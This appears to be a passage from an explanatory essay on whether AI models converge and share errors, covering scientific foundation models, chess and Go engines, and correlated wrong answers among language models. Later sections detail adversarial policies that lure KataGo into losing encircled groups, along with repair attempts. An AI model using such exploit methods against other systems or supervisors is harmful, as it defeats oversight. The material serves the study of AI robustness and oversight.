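Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, looked for convergence among 59 existing models, most of which scientists use to study molecules, materials and proteins. Some models take the positions of atoms in space as input, others a molecule written as a string of letters, and others the sequence of a protein. Quantum mechanics governs all this matter, but solving its equations exactly is impractical for most materials, so developers commonly train models on energies from approximate calculations. Models trained on the same calculations can share the approximation's errors.

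On materials like those in the training data, models that predicted energy more accurately had encodings more similar to those of the best model. Weak models differed from the best one and from each other. This pattern is consistent with accuracy drawing the models together, but shared data also played a large part. Models with different architectures trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets.

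Edamadaka and colleagues then tested the models on large, complex molecules that most of them had not been trained to handle. Nearly all predicted energy badly, yet their encodings carried almost the same information, and all lacked features needed for accurate prediction. The models now grouped by architecture instead of by training data. Their encodings were similar in the overall arrangement of the molecules, but by nearest neighbours the models were less alike than on familiar materials. The weak models thus resembled each other on these molecules, although a weak model had tended to stand out from the others on familiar inputs.

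The MACE-OFF family of models was among the most accurate on small molecules, but its encodings were unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that it had specialised too narrowly, and one of the other models did beat it on a broader set of molecules. But MACE-OFF was trained on small molecules and most of the other models on materials, which could also explain why its encodings differed. A supervisor who rejected MACE-OFF because of its unusual encodings would have lost one of the best models for small molecules.

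The researchers recommend training on a much wider range of matter. This would make many unfamiliar inputs familiar, and so make errors on them easier to expose, but developers can only do it for matter on which they can get data. In the meantime, a model's encodings can help identify inputs on which it is likely to be wrong. When the researchers plotted one model's encodings of 150,000 familiar materials and 150,000 unfamiliar molecules, many of the molecules fell well outside the cluster of materials, and the model's errors were larger there. A supervisor could measure an input's distance from the familiar cluster without knowing the correct answers, and trust agreement between models less as that distance grew.

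## Game engines compared with human theory and with one another

The networks that learned mechanics rediscovered laws already in textbooks. Chess and Go programs play better than any human, and the rules of these games determine a right answer for every position, even when nobody has worked it out. Some of the programs were trained without any human games. Agreement between these programs and people is therefore a better test of convergence than agreement between language models trained on the same web pages.

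### One true value for each position

In chess and Go, players take turns, see the whole board and roll no dice. Every position is therefore a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, if both sides play perfectly. The rules settle the value of a finished game. One move earlier, the player to move has a won position if at least one legal move wins, a lost position if every move loses, and a drawn position otherwise. Working backwards in this way gives a value to every position, including the first. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to finish the calculation, but each position still has a value.

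A position's value often doesn't determine which move to play. If three moves all keep a draw, three perfect players could each choose a different one.

Misjudging positions also loses games. A program that mistakes a lost position for a draw will sometimes steer into it, and will then lose to an opponent good enough to find the winning moves. But when a program trains against itself, both sides use the same weights and tend to make the same errors, so neither may play the move that would expose one.

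### Learning from self-play

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. It began with random weights and chose each move in three steps:

1. The network takes a position and returns a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
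2. A search tries out hundreds of continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good estimates so far, or that it has seldom tried. The estimate at the end of each continuation updates the assessment of the moves that led there.
3. The program plays a move, usually the one that the search explored most.
Write *z* for the result of the finished game and π for the share of the search that each move received. Apart from a small penalty for large weights, training minimises

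(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*.

If the network estimated +0.5 and the player lost, the first term is 2.25, whereas an estimate of −0.5 would have made it 0.25. The second term trains the network to match the search, which usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The improved network then makes the next search better.

However, *z* is the result of a game between two fallible players, not the true value of the position. If neither player can find the win in a won position, the network will learn that such positions are drawn.

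### Human theory, confirmed and corrected

After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. Stockfish was a leading chess engine that at the time relied on evaluation rules written by people. Silver and colleagues also examined the twelve openings that appeared more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero had found all twelve by itself and played each frequently during training.

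People reached these openings by widening their range of first moves, while AlphaZero reached them by narrowing its range. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) measured the variety of first moves in recorded human games. Before 1800, nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn, so the variety was equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, it had grown to about 3.7. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves equally likely and narrowed them to the equivalent of seven or eight. AlphaZero also learned piece values close to those in beginners' books. It had no access to those books, so the game itself is the best explanation for the match.

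Most players believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) found some support for this. When AlphaZero played itself at one second per move, White scored 51.8% of the points. At one minute per move, White scored 50.8% and more games were drawn. This evidence is limited because both sides used the same weights. If there were a winning plan that AlphaZero could not find, neither side would have played it, and the trend would have been the same.

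Other programs corrected the experts. In backgammon, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which learned by self-play in the early 1990s, agreed with much of what strong players believed but handled some opening rolls differently, and tournament players adopted its choices. (Backgammon uses dice, so its positions have an average result instead of a certain one.)

Go on a 7×7 board is small enough that people have spent decades looking for perfect play. The long-standing consensus of many attempted solutions was that Black wins by 9 points under Japanese rules. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play, helped find a strong cutting move for White that earlier solvers had missed, and KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) therefore puts the margin at 8. Under Chinese rules, which score the board slightly differently, Black wins by 9 in both the old and new lines of play, so solvers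 could overlook the move and still get the right answer.

Another program had played the critical moves in 2011, but it made mistakes afterwards, and nobody recognised what it had found. KataGo's analysis also confirmed many of the earlier human lines, including a move that Japanese players found before 1990 and some later solvers forgot. Its developers consider the figure of 8 likely but not proven.

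### Different moves, same value

In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Black can reply by bringing out the other knight, which is called the Berlin Defence, or by attacking the bishop with a pawn. McGrath and colleagues compared four AlphaZero runs that started from different random seeds. The table gives the probability that each network assigned to each reply before any search.

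| Training run | Berlin Defence | Pawn attacks the bishop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

These runs shared a design, an objective and a development team, so they were about as far from independent as separate runs can be. Yet two of the networks favour one reply and two favour the other. In chess theory, there is no major difference between the two replies, so all four networks may be right, and the split is not a sign of error.

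Agreement on a move can be just as uninformative. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* lists four opening moves that all seem optimal on a 9×9 Go board. Strong programs choose one of them most often and almost never choose another, which is nearer the edge. That move probably requires more accurate play later, which makes it less attractive in practice even if its true value is the same.

Some disagreements over value also disappear on inspection. McGrath and colleagues found that a simple formula applied to AlphaZero's internal encodings could predict more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish 8's scores. Among the positions where the prediction was furthest off, the formula favored White more than Stockfish did in twelve, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules don't need to allow for such a capture, because its search plays out exchanges before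 applying them. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to look ahead. The two engines might therefore have agreed once Stockfish had searched these positions.

### Conflicts over who is ahead

Two engines contradict each other when one treats a position as won and the other treats it as drawn, since at least one must be wrong. Such contradictions can be hard to identify because engines normally report a numerical score rather than a win, draw or loss. In chess, a score of +1.00 traditionally meant an advantage worth one pawn. But an extra pawn often wins in an endgame and may not win from the opening. *What Your Engine is Trying to Tell You* (Kaufman, 2024) explains that this is one reason strong engines began to score an extra pawn far above +1.00 in the endgame and below +1.00 in the opening. Scores of +0.2 and +0.6 may both describe a drawn position,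 and the same score can mean different things in engines from different decades.

This complicates the well-known example of the Berlin Defence, which helped Vladimir Kramnik take the world championship from Garry Kasparov in 2000. Its main line exchanges the queens early and leaves Black with doubled pawns and no right to castle. Kasparov never beat it in the match. Schulz (2025), in *25 Years Ago*, writes that Kasparov's computer-assisted preparation was less effective in such long-term positions, and Wedberg, in *Kramnik-kasparov 2000*, calls the opening "less suited for computer analysis". These accounts support a weaker claim than the story sometimes told, that engines of the 1990s misled Kasparov by putting White clearly ahead in this endgame.

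Experts did not agree about it either. ChessBase's *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* reports that when Kramnik later drew with the Berlin against the program Fritz, the grandmaster Nigel Short insisted that White had good winning chances in these endgames. Most other commentators trusted Kramnik's judgement. Players now generally consider the endgame equal or very slightly better for White. The Berlin became the main reply in two of the four AlphaZero runs, which would be strange if it left White clearly ahead. The case is therefore good evidence that opinion changed, but it doesn't reliably show how much the old engines differed from the new ones.

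The grandmaster Matthew Sadler documented a clearer conflict, between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. In a game he describes in *Tigran Petrosian's engine-like wisdom*, Stockfish's score moved from 1.11 on move 21 to 0.16 on move 35, so it rated its own chances as much improved. Leela kept the same assessment throughout and predicted the course of the game fairly accurately. One game can't establish which engine judges such positions better.

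According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Leela beat Stockfish in a championship final in 2019 with 14 wins, 7 losses and 79 draws, and again in 2020 with 17 wins, 12 losses and 71 draws. Stockfish won the next final. A player can lose from a level position only by making a mistake, so unless the organisers' starting positions were already lost, each engine exposed errors in the other, and the two did not share all their weaknesses at that stage.

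Chess engines did share some errors. The physicist Roger Penrose's institute publicised a chess problem in which Black has a huge advantage in material, but the pieces are so hemmed in that White can draw by shuffling the king. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* confirmed that engines put Black far ahead, and reported that Fritz still judged the position decisive after three-quarters of a billion calculations. Business Standard's *Chess 1244* adds that an engine playing White would find the right moves and draw, even while evaluating its own position as losing. Engines that counted material in similar ways gave the same false value, so someone comparing their scores would have been misled unless they also had the engines play the position out, which would have shown the draw.

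### Deeper search and special training

On a 9×9 Go board, Black can open on the 3-4 point, three lines from one edge and four from another. KataGo's earlier networks rated this move poorly, but deep search found a narrow path by which Black seemed to survive. The developers explored the opening with hundreds of millions of search steps and could not refute it.

KataGo's developers then trained a network specifically for the 9×9 board. With it, they confirmed that Black survives the old line, but they also found a different reply for White that appears to win by a small margin. The verdict had gone from doubtful to playable to probably lost. The earlier search was enormous, but a network with blind spots had guided it, so it could easily have focused on the wrong moves. The developers are not confident of the latest verdict and say that a few corrections could reverse it again.

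The same approach changed the answer to one of the hardest known Go problems, number 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. The task is to find the result of perfect play by both sides from a crowded position. In a solution published in 1988, one of the two main lines ended with Black ahead by 3 points. According to Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Yin and Yang* (2019), Joachim Meinhardt then found a corner move that twentieth-century professionals had all missed, and it gained White 5 points in that line. He and his fellow solvers found improvements for both sides, and by 2015 their best line again had Black winning by 3.

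A developer of KataGo wrote on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street that, as far as the team knew, all earlier Go programs had failed almost completely on the problem, including an ordinary version of KataGo. The problem combines unusual shapes with long-distance fights, and training on ordinary games had left the programs weak at both. Asking several of them would have produced many wrong answers with the same cause.

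The team trained KataGo for one more week, starting about 70% of its practice games from positions in the problem. It learned to play most of the surprising moves that people had found, including one of the strangest, which it began playing only in the last few days of training. It also produced three new moves that changed the result from a 3-point win for Black to a 1- or 2-point win for White. The human solvers analyzed the new moves and concluded that White wins by 1 point.

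People and KataGo confirmed much of each other's work here and corrected the rest, but they were not fully independent. The team started many of KataGo's training games from positions in the human solutions so that it could analyse them. KataGo was not told which moves people thought were best, so it still had to evaluate them itself. The developers warn that it remains overconfident or underconfident in some lines, and the problem is still unsolved in the strict sense.

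### Shared data

Analysts often compare Stockfish with Leela because they work so differently. In 2017, Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero, whose method Leela follows, examined about 80,000 and relied on a neural network to choose them. Stockfish later adopted a much smaller neural network to evaluate positions, and the engines have since become less independent.

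In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* announced that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on Leela's data, which the project makes freely available. For version 14, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. By version 18, the team could train networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela.

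A network that learns from Leela's evaluations will tend to learn Leela's misjudgements too, just as a language model trained on another model's answers tends to learn that model's errors. Stockfish's search may still catch some of them, because it examines far more positions than Leela's and can correct a poor initial evaluation by calculating further. But agreement between the two engines' scores is now weaker evidence that the scores are right than it was when Leela and Stockfish met in 2019, and one can't detect this change from the scores alone.

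### Detecting copied engines

Around 2010, chess programmers were more suspicious of agreement between engines, because people were releasing engines secretly derived from other people's code. Don Dailey's *Similarity Detector Available* offered a way to find them. His tool gave two engines the same 2,000 positions and counted how often they chose the same move. RobboLito matched Rybka 3 on 67% of them. A later version used 8,238 positions.

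The website of Rebel, a chess engine by Ed Schröder, describes a 2019 test of 135 engines. The testers limited each engine to looking one move ahead, because engines that search deeply tend to find the same good moves even if they have no common origin. Apparently unconnected engines agreed on 30% to 40% of positions. The testers treated 60% agreement as a warning sign, a threshold programmers had chosen by majority opinion. In *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum*, Whittington and Schröder (2019) repeated the test with 160,000 positions and again found sharp rises in similarity between particular engines.

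High agreement might also come from independent programmers discovering the same good rules. In the case of the engine Houdini, a sudden jump in agreement with one rival, Stockfish 7, looks more like borrowing. Houdini 4 matched Stockfish 7 on 40% of positions, and Houdini 5, which was much stronger, matched it on 62%. If strength alone had caused the rise, other strong engines should have matched Stockfish as closely, but Houdini 4, already far better than any human, agreed with it no more than unconnected engines did. Hair, in *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections Revisited*, found that most cases of high similarity involved a program whose code was public. This also suggests borrowing, though neither fact proves that anyone copied.

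Superhuman engines from separate projects could disagree on most moves in a shallow search and still choose the same moves after a deep one. Agreement is more likely to come from the game if it appears only with deep search, and from a common source if it is already there in shallow search. The test covered only engines with a traditional search, so the figures may differ for programs like Leela.

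Two engines that often choose different moves aren't necessarily independent either. Versions of Stockfish one year of development apart chose the same move 74% of the time, versions five years apart 50%, and versions nine years apart 39%, which is no higher than the rate for unrelated engines.

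## Game engines checked against perfect play and against adversaries

Comparing engines with one another can show that they differ, but not which is right. For some games and positions, exhaustive calculation has established which moves are correct, so researchers can mark each of an engine's moves as right or wrong.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes three kinds of solution to a game. An ultra-weak solution shows only who wins from the starting position. A weak solution also gives the moves that achieve this result against any opponent, and a strong solution gives the best move in every possible position. Chess is too large to solve in any of these ways, but programmers have built strong solutions for its endgames, called tablebases, by working backwards from every checkmate with a few pieces on the board. Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting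 the kings.

Some of the results surprised experts. For more than a century, players thought a knight could usually hold out against two bishops if the defender reached a certain setup. The computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated this endgame in 1983 and found that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves.

Engine evaluations have also been checked against perfect play. In 2023, the Japanese researcher Hiroki Takizawa announced a weak solution of Othello, in which perfect play leads to a draw. Strong Othello programs had long pointed to a draw, so their consensus was right about the starting position. But there are only three possible results (a win, a loss or a draw), and programs can be right about the start of a game while misjudging many later positions. This happened in Awari, an African game in which players move seeds between pits. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and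 Müller, 2025) recounts that people assumed the two top Awari programs were almost perfect until a complete solution showed that they played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

Husna and Müller also describe tests of Leela Chess Zero against chess tablebases. More training and deeper search both made its moves much more accurate. But in some positions the network rated the correct move highest, and a short search then switched to a wrong one. Even with deep search, the strongest available network still made mistakes in some difficult five-piece endgames.

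### Strong play without perfect play

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained small programs by AlphaZero's method on two games that have exact solvers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four discs wins. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

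The first player can always win Chomp on a board with more than one square. If taking only the bottom-right square were a losing start, the opponent would have a winning reply. But every first move removes the bottom-right square, so the first player could have started with that reply and reached the same position. This argument proves that a winning first move exists without identifying it.

On a square board, the winning move is easy to find. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answers each move in one with the same move in the other. Kong and colleagues' program discovered this strategy and used it in the games they recorded on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, where it played a winning move whenever it had one.

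Nobody has found such a simple rule for rectangular boards in general, and the program failed on them. The researchers trained each version three times from different random seeds, played 60 games in each setting, and counted how often its moves matched the solver's best moves. They also trained a version with extra supervision from the solver.

| Game and training | Matches in full games | Matches in random positions | Perfect games out of 60 |
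|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, self-play only | 78.5% | 58.9% | 0 |
| Connect Four, with solver's help | 84.9% | 76.8% | 0 |
| Chomp 9×10, self-play only | 60.9% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver's help | 94.8% | 100% | 34 |
| Chomp 10×11, self-play only | 47.4% | 40.0% | 0 |
| Chomp 10×11, with solver's help | 100% | 82.9% | 60 |

The Connect Four figures slightly understate the program's skill, because the solver counts a slow win as a mistake when a faster one is available. In Chomp, the researchers counted only positions with a winning move, so every miss gave away a win. The sample of random positions is also small, with at most 56 in any setting.

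These programs are tiny by competitive standards. The Chomp networks had 9 blocks of layers with 128 channels each, while the version of Leela Chess Zero that Zhou and Riis examined had 30 blocks with 384 channels, or roughly 30 times as many weights. The Chomp programs trained on 7,000 games and the Connect Four programs on 14,000, compared with 44 million games of chess for AlphaZero. Applying these percentages to competitive engines would therefore be a mistake.

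Self-play preserved the errors. In 117 of the 814 Connect Four positions that the solver scored as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent failed to exploit the advantage. Self-play training treats such positions as good. Extra supervision from the solver greatly improved the play of networks with the same design, so the networks could represent much better moves than self-play had taught them.

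The study offers less evidence about whether separate programs make the same mistakes. In all 120 self-play-only games on the rectangular boards, the first move was wrong, whichever seed the training started from. But the 10×11 board has 110 possible first moves and only one of them wins, so even programs that chose at random would nearly always all choose losing moves. Kong and colleagues also tried a variant whose network received the last three board positions instead of one. In the example games they printed, the two kinds of program opened with different losing moves on both boards, so a supervisor who compared those openings would at least have seen a disagreement.

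### Games that depend on odd and even

Size may not be the only obstacle. Zhou and Riis studied Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If every heap has one counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd and loses when it is even. For larger heaps, the player to move is losing if every column has an even number of 1s when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another. Heaps of 1, 4 and 5, for example, are 001, 100 and 101, so the player to move loses.

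A person can apply this rule in seconds, but it is hard for a neural network to learn from examples. In Nim with heaps of one counter, overlooking a single heap reverses the answer, whereas a chess player who sees most of the board can usually make a good guess about who is ahead. A nearly correct rule for Nim is therefore no better than a guess, and training has no gradual path from a poor rule to a good one. Wrong results from self-play make the pattern even harder to find.

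Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, the network correctly judged who was winning about 90% of the time. With six, its accuracy was a little over 60%, and with seven it was close to 50%, the same as guessing, even though the seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions. Yet the seven-heap program's rating, based on games against its earlier versions, rose for about 420 rounds of training before it levelled off. Someone who measured progress only by that rating would have thought the program was learning the game.

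Some researchers call a program a champion if it gets the best result from the usual starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in any position. A champion can steer each game toward positions it handles well. Kong and colleagues' solver-assisted Chomp program was a champion on the 10×11 board, where it played 60 perfect games, but it missed the best move in about one in six random positions. People usually rank engines by game results, which are a better test of a champion than of an expert.

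Competitive engines also have such gaps. In a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela's search failed to find it after more than a million steps. Leela mainly searches the moves its network favors, and the network had favored other moves. Zhou and Riis note that a traditional chess search would typically find such a mate almost instantly. An engine with a different search method can therefore catch an error that a second copy of Leela would probably repeat.

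### KataGo on solved Go endgames

KataGo is far larger than the programs in these experiments and plays Go far better than any person. Husna and Müller tested it on endgames that an exact solver can solve because the board has divided into separate small fights. They started with 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White can win by half a point, but often only one or two first moves are correct.

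With 100 search steps, KataGo solved 74% of these problems on average. As the search was repeatedly doubled, up to 102,400 steps, the success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, almost all of a long search went into a losing move, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning with the only winning move never exceeded 40%. In a modified version of another problem, KataGo chose a winning move after a short search but abandoned it after a longer one, because the network gave winning and losing moves nearly the same score.

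KataGo did better on positions taken from later in the endgames, where more moves tend to win. When it played the solver from winning positions of this kind, it won 90.8% of the time. Many of its mistakes involved long corridors of empty points, where several moves have similar values and the network often chose a simple capture that was worth slightly less.

These results suggest that deep search does not always remove errors that engines have picked up from a common source. If the network also misjudges the positions that the search reaches, more search can make the engine settle on a losing move. Two engines with the same weakness could then increasingly agree on wrong moves as they search deeper.

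### The encircled groups

The clearest known error shared by separate superhuman programs concerns a basic part of Go. Players place stones on the crossings of a grid and remove a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Suppose White's stones form a closed ring around a small Black group, and Black surrounds the ring from outside. White must save the ring before Black fills the remaining empty points next to it. KataGo, playing White, often fails to do so and loses the ring and the game.

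Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found this weakness by training an adversary, a program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule that blocked this trick and trained again, the second adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring.

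Wang and colleagues' adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting well above human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo had 10 million steps, which can take more than an hour per move. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captured its stones. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion steps on each of five positions that it could still have won, and it chose a losing move in all five.

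The adversary beat KataGo despite being a poor Go player. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and an author who was new to Go beat it. Its training used about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then tested the adversary, without further training, against two superhuman programs it had never played, Facebook's ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, the Go project that inspired Leela Chess Zero. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and a novice would have no realistic chance. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it planned its moves assuming its opponent would reply as KataGo does.

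People could adjust their play to each program, and they did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong Go player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 search steps per move, and other players used the method against ELF, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

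David Wu, KataGo's developer, made a more direct comparison. He gave test positions with encircled rings to Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another separate copy of AlphaZero's method, and all three badly misjudged whether the rings were safe, just as KataGo did. The teams had trained their programs separately, but all had used self-play, guided search and a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods.

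### Learning a wrong rule and keeping it

To judge whether a group will survive, a convolutional network has to combine information from neighbouring points across the whole group. Wu suggested that the network learns a local shortcut that works for ordinary groups but fails on large rings.

Such a shortcut could fail by double counting. The network might pass a count of nearby empty points from stone to stone. This would give the right total for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the count can return to where it started, so the network adds the same points again and judges the group to be much safer than it is.

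Once a network has learned such a rule, training does little to replace it, because the rule gives the right answer in almost every game and large encircled rings are rare. Moving toward the correct method would make the network less accurate before it brought any improvement. Separate runs could each learn the same shortcut first and then keep it, as Wu thinks happened here.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that a specific part of KataGo is responsible for its errors on rings. They compared its internal activity on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels differed sharply in the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results are consistent with a faulty rule about rings, but they don't show what the rule is.

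### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's practice games to start from positions with encircled rings, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this and two other repairs would stop adversaries that had a chance to adapt.

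In another repair, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in most games, but the last adversary and a newly trained one both found rings of stones that it misjudged.

The third repair replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. If Wu's account were complete, the change might have removed the weakness. The researchers trained the transformer only on games it played against itself, so it could not have copied the flaw from KataGo's games. It reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

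| Program | Search steps per move | Games lost to an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after training on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries won by capturing rings. Some used longer rings, others put fewer stones inside, and all the versions would be about equally easy for a person to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack that needs no ring. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The adversary using this attack won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 search steps per move, but it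 did worse when KataGo searched more.

The repairs made attacks harder but did not teach KataGo a rule that covers every ring. The newly trained adversary won 81% of its games against the arms-race version at 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096. A developer who tested the repaired program only against the original adversary would have concluded that the problem was gone.

The transformer is the most informative case on shared errors. It had a different architecture from KataGo and shared no training games with it, yet at 512 steps it still lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is another likely cause, but they say the problem could lie in deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. They report that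 another team's hybrid of the two architectures did better than a convolutional network on a set of ring positions but remained vulnerable.

### Why similar opponents never found it

In self-play, a network that rates a ring as safe will seldom defend or attack it. Neither side loses a game because of this mistake, so the results don't correct it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning also discourages a program from exploring unusual plans.

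Matches between engines could not easily expose the flaw either. KataGo beat Leela Zero and ELF early in its development, but all three misjudged rings. Professionals and amateurs had studied with KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversary did. People who used KataGo to find good moves had no reason to try a plan that looks terrible against a competent opponent.

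Amateurs avoid the trap despite being weaker players than KataGo, because beginners learn to count the empty points next to a group, and counting works the same way whether the group is a line, a clump or a ring. Amateurs misjudge many positions that KataGo handles correctly, but they make different mistakes, so even a weak player's doubt about a ring is useful evidence when four superhuman programs agree that the ring is safe.

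How often engines share an error also depends on who chooses the positions. In ordinary games, large encircled rings are rare, and agreement between KataGo and Leela Zero on who is winning may be very reliable. Against the adversary, such rings appear in nearly every game. A shared-error rate measured on typical questions can therefore be far too low for questions that someone selected because the models get them wrong. Even without hostile intent, a developer who searches many designs for one that several models all rate highly may end up with a design that exploits a mistake they share.

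## Language models' errors, measured against known answers

For language models, the nearest equivalent of an exact solver is a test with an answer key. Researchers can use such a test to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this rate for hundreds of models, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards that rank models. The last column gives the expected rate if models that erred had picked among the wrong options at random.

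| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Nearly every pair of models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Some of this is unsurprising, because writers of multiple-choice tests include tempting wrong options, and students who miss a question tend to pick the same ones.

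More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. The study's regression predicts 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52% for two that are each one below. Being from the same company raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. A supervisor who picks strong models from separate companies therefore avoids only a small part of the overlap.

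*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found an even higher rate, 87%, on questions where chance would give 33%. If that average includes questions that only one model missed, which automatically count as 100%, the rate among models that failed together is lower. The majority vote of the 15 models scored 84%, which beat all but four of them and their average of about 75%. The researchers concluded that consensus doesn't help, because the vote did worse than the best model, but a supervisor without an answer key wouldn't know which four models to prefer. Shared errors still lowered the vote's accuracy a lot, since the majority of 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy as the models would be right about 98% of the time.

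### Why accurate models match more often

A higher same-wrong-answer rate doesn't necessarily make agreement less reliable. Suppose two weak models both miss 40 questions out of 100. On ten of these, both choose the same tempting wrong option. On the other 30, they guess among three wrong options and match on ten. They give the same wrong answer on 20 of the 40, or 50%. Two stronger models both miss nine of the ten tempting questions, again choosing the same option, and only three of the other 30, where they match once. Their rate is 10 out of 12, or 83%, but they give the same wrong answer on 10 questions instead of 20.

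Models that improve by learning facts will tend to follow this pattern, because a growing share of the questions they still miss will be the traps. The leaderboard trend is therefore a reason for concern about the errors that remain, but it doesn't show that the total number of shared errors is growing.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy. They called their measure CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares the agreement *A* between two models with the agreement *E* expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

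CAPA = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

To calculate *A*, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, add the results for all the options, and average over the questions. The expected agreement is

*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) × average of 1/(*n* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and *n* is the number of options. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and a score of 1 means that they always agree.

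Models X and Y, the invented pair, were right on six and seven of ten questions and agreed on eight. If each assigns probability 1 to its answers, *A* is 0.8. *E* is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.46, so CAPA is 0.34/0.54, or 0.63. An older measure, error consistency, uses only whether each model was right or wrong. It is higher for the same pair, at 0.78, because it counts the question on which they gave different wrong answers as an agreement.

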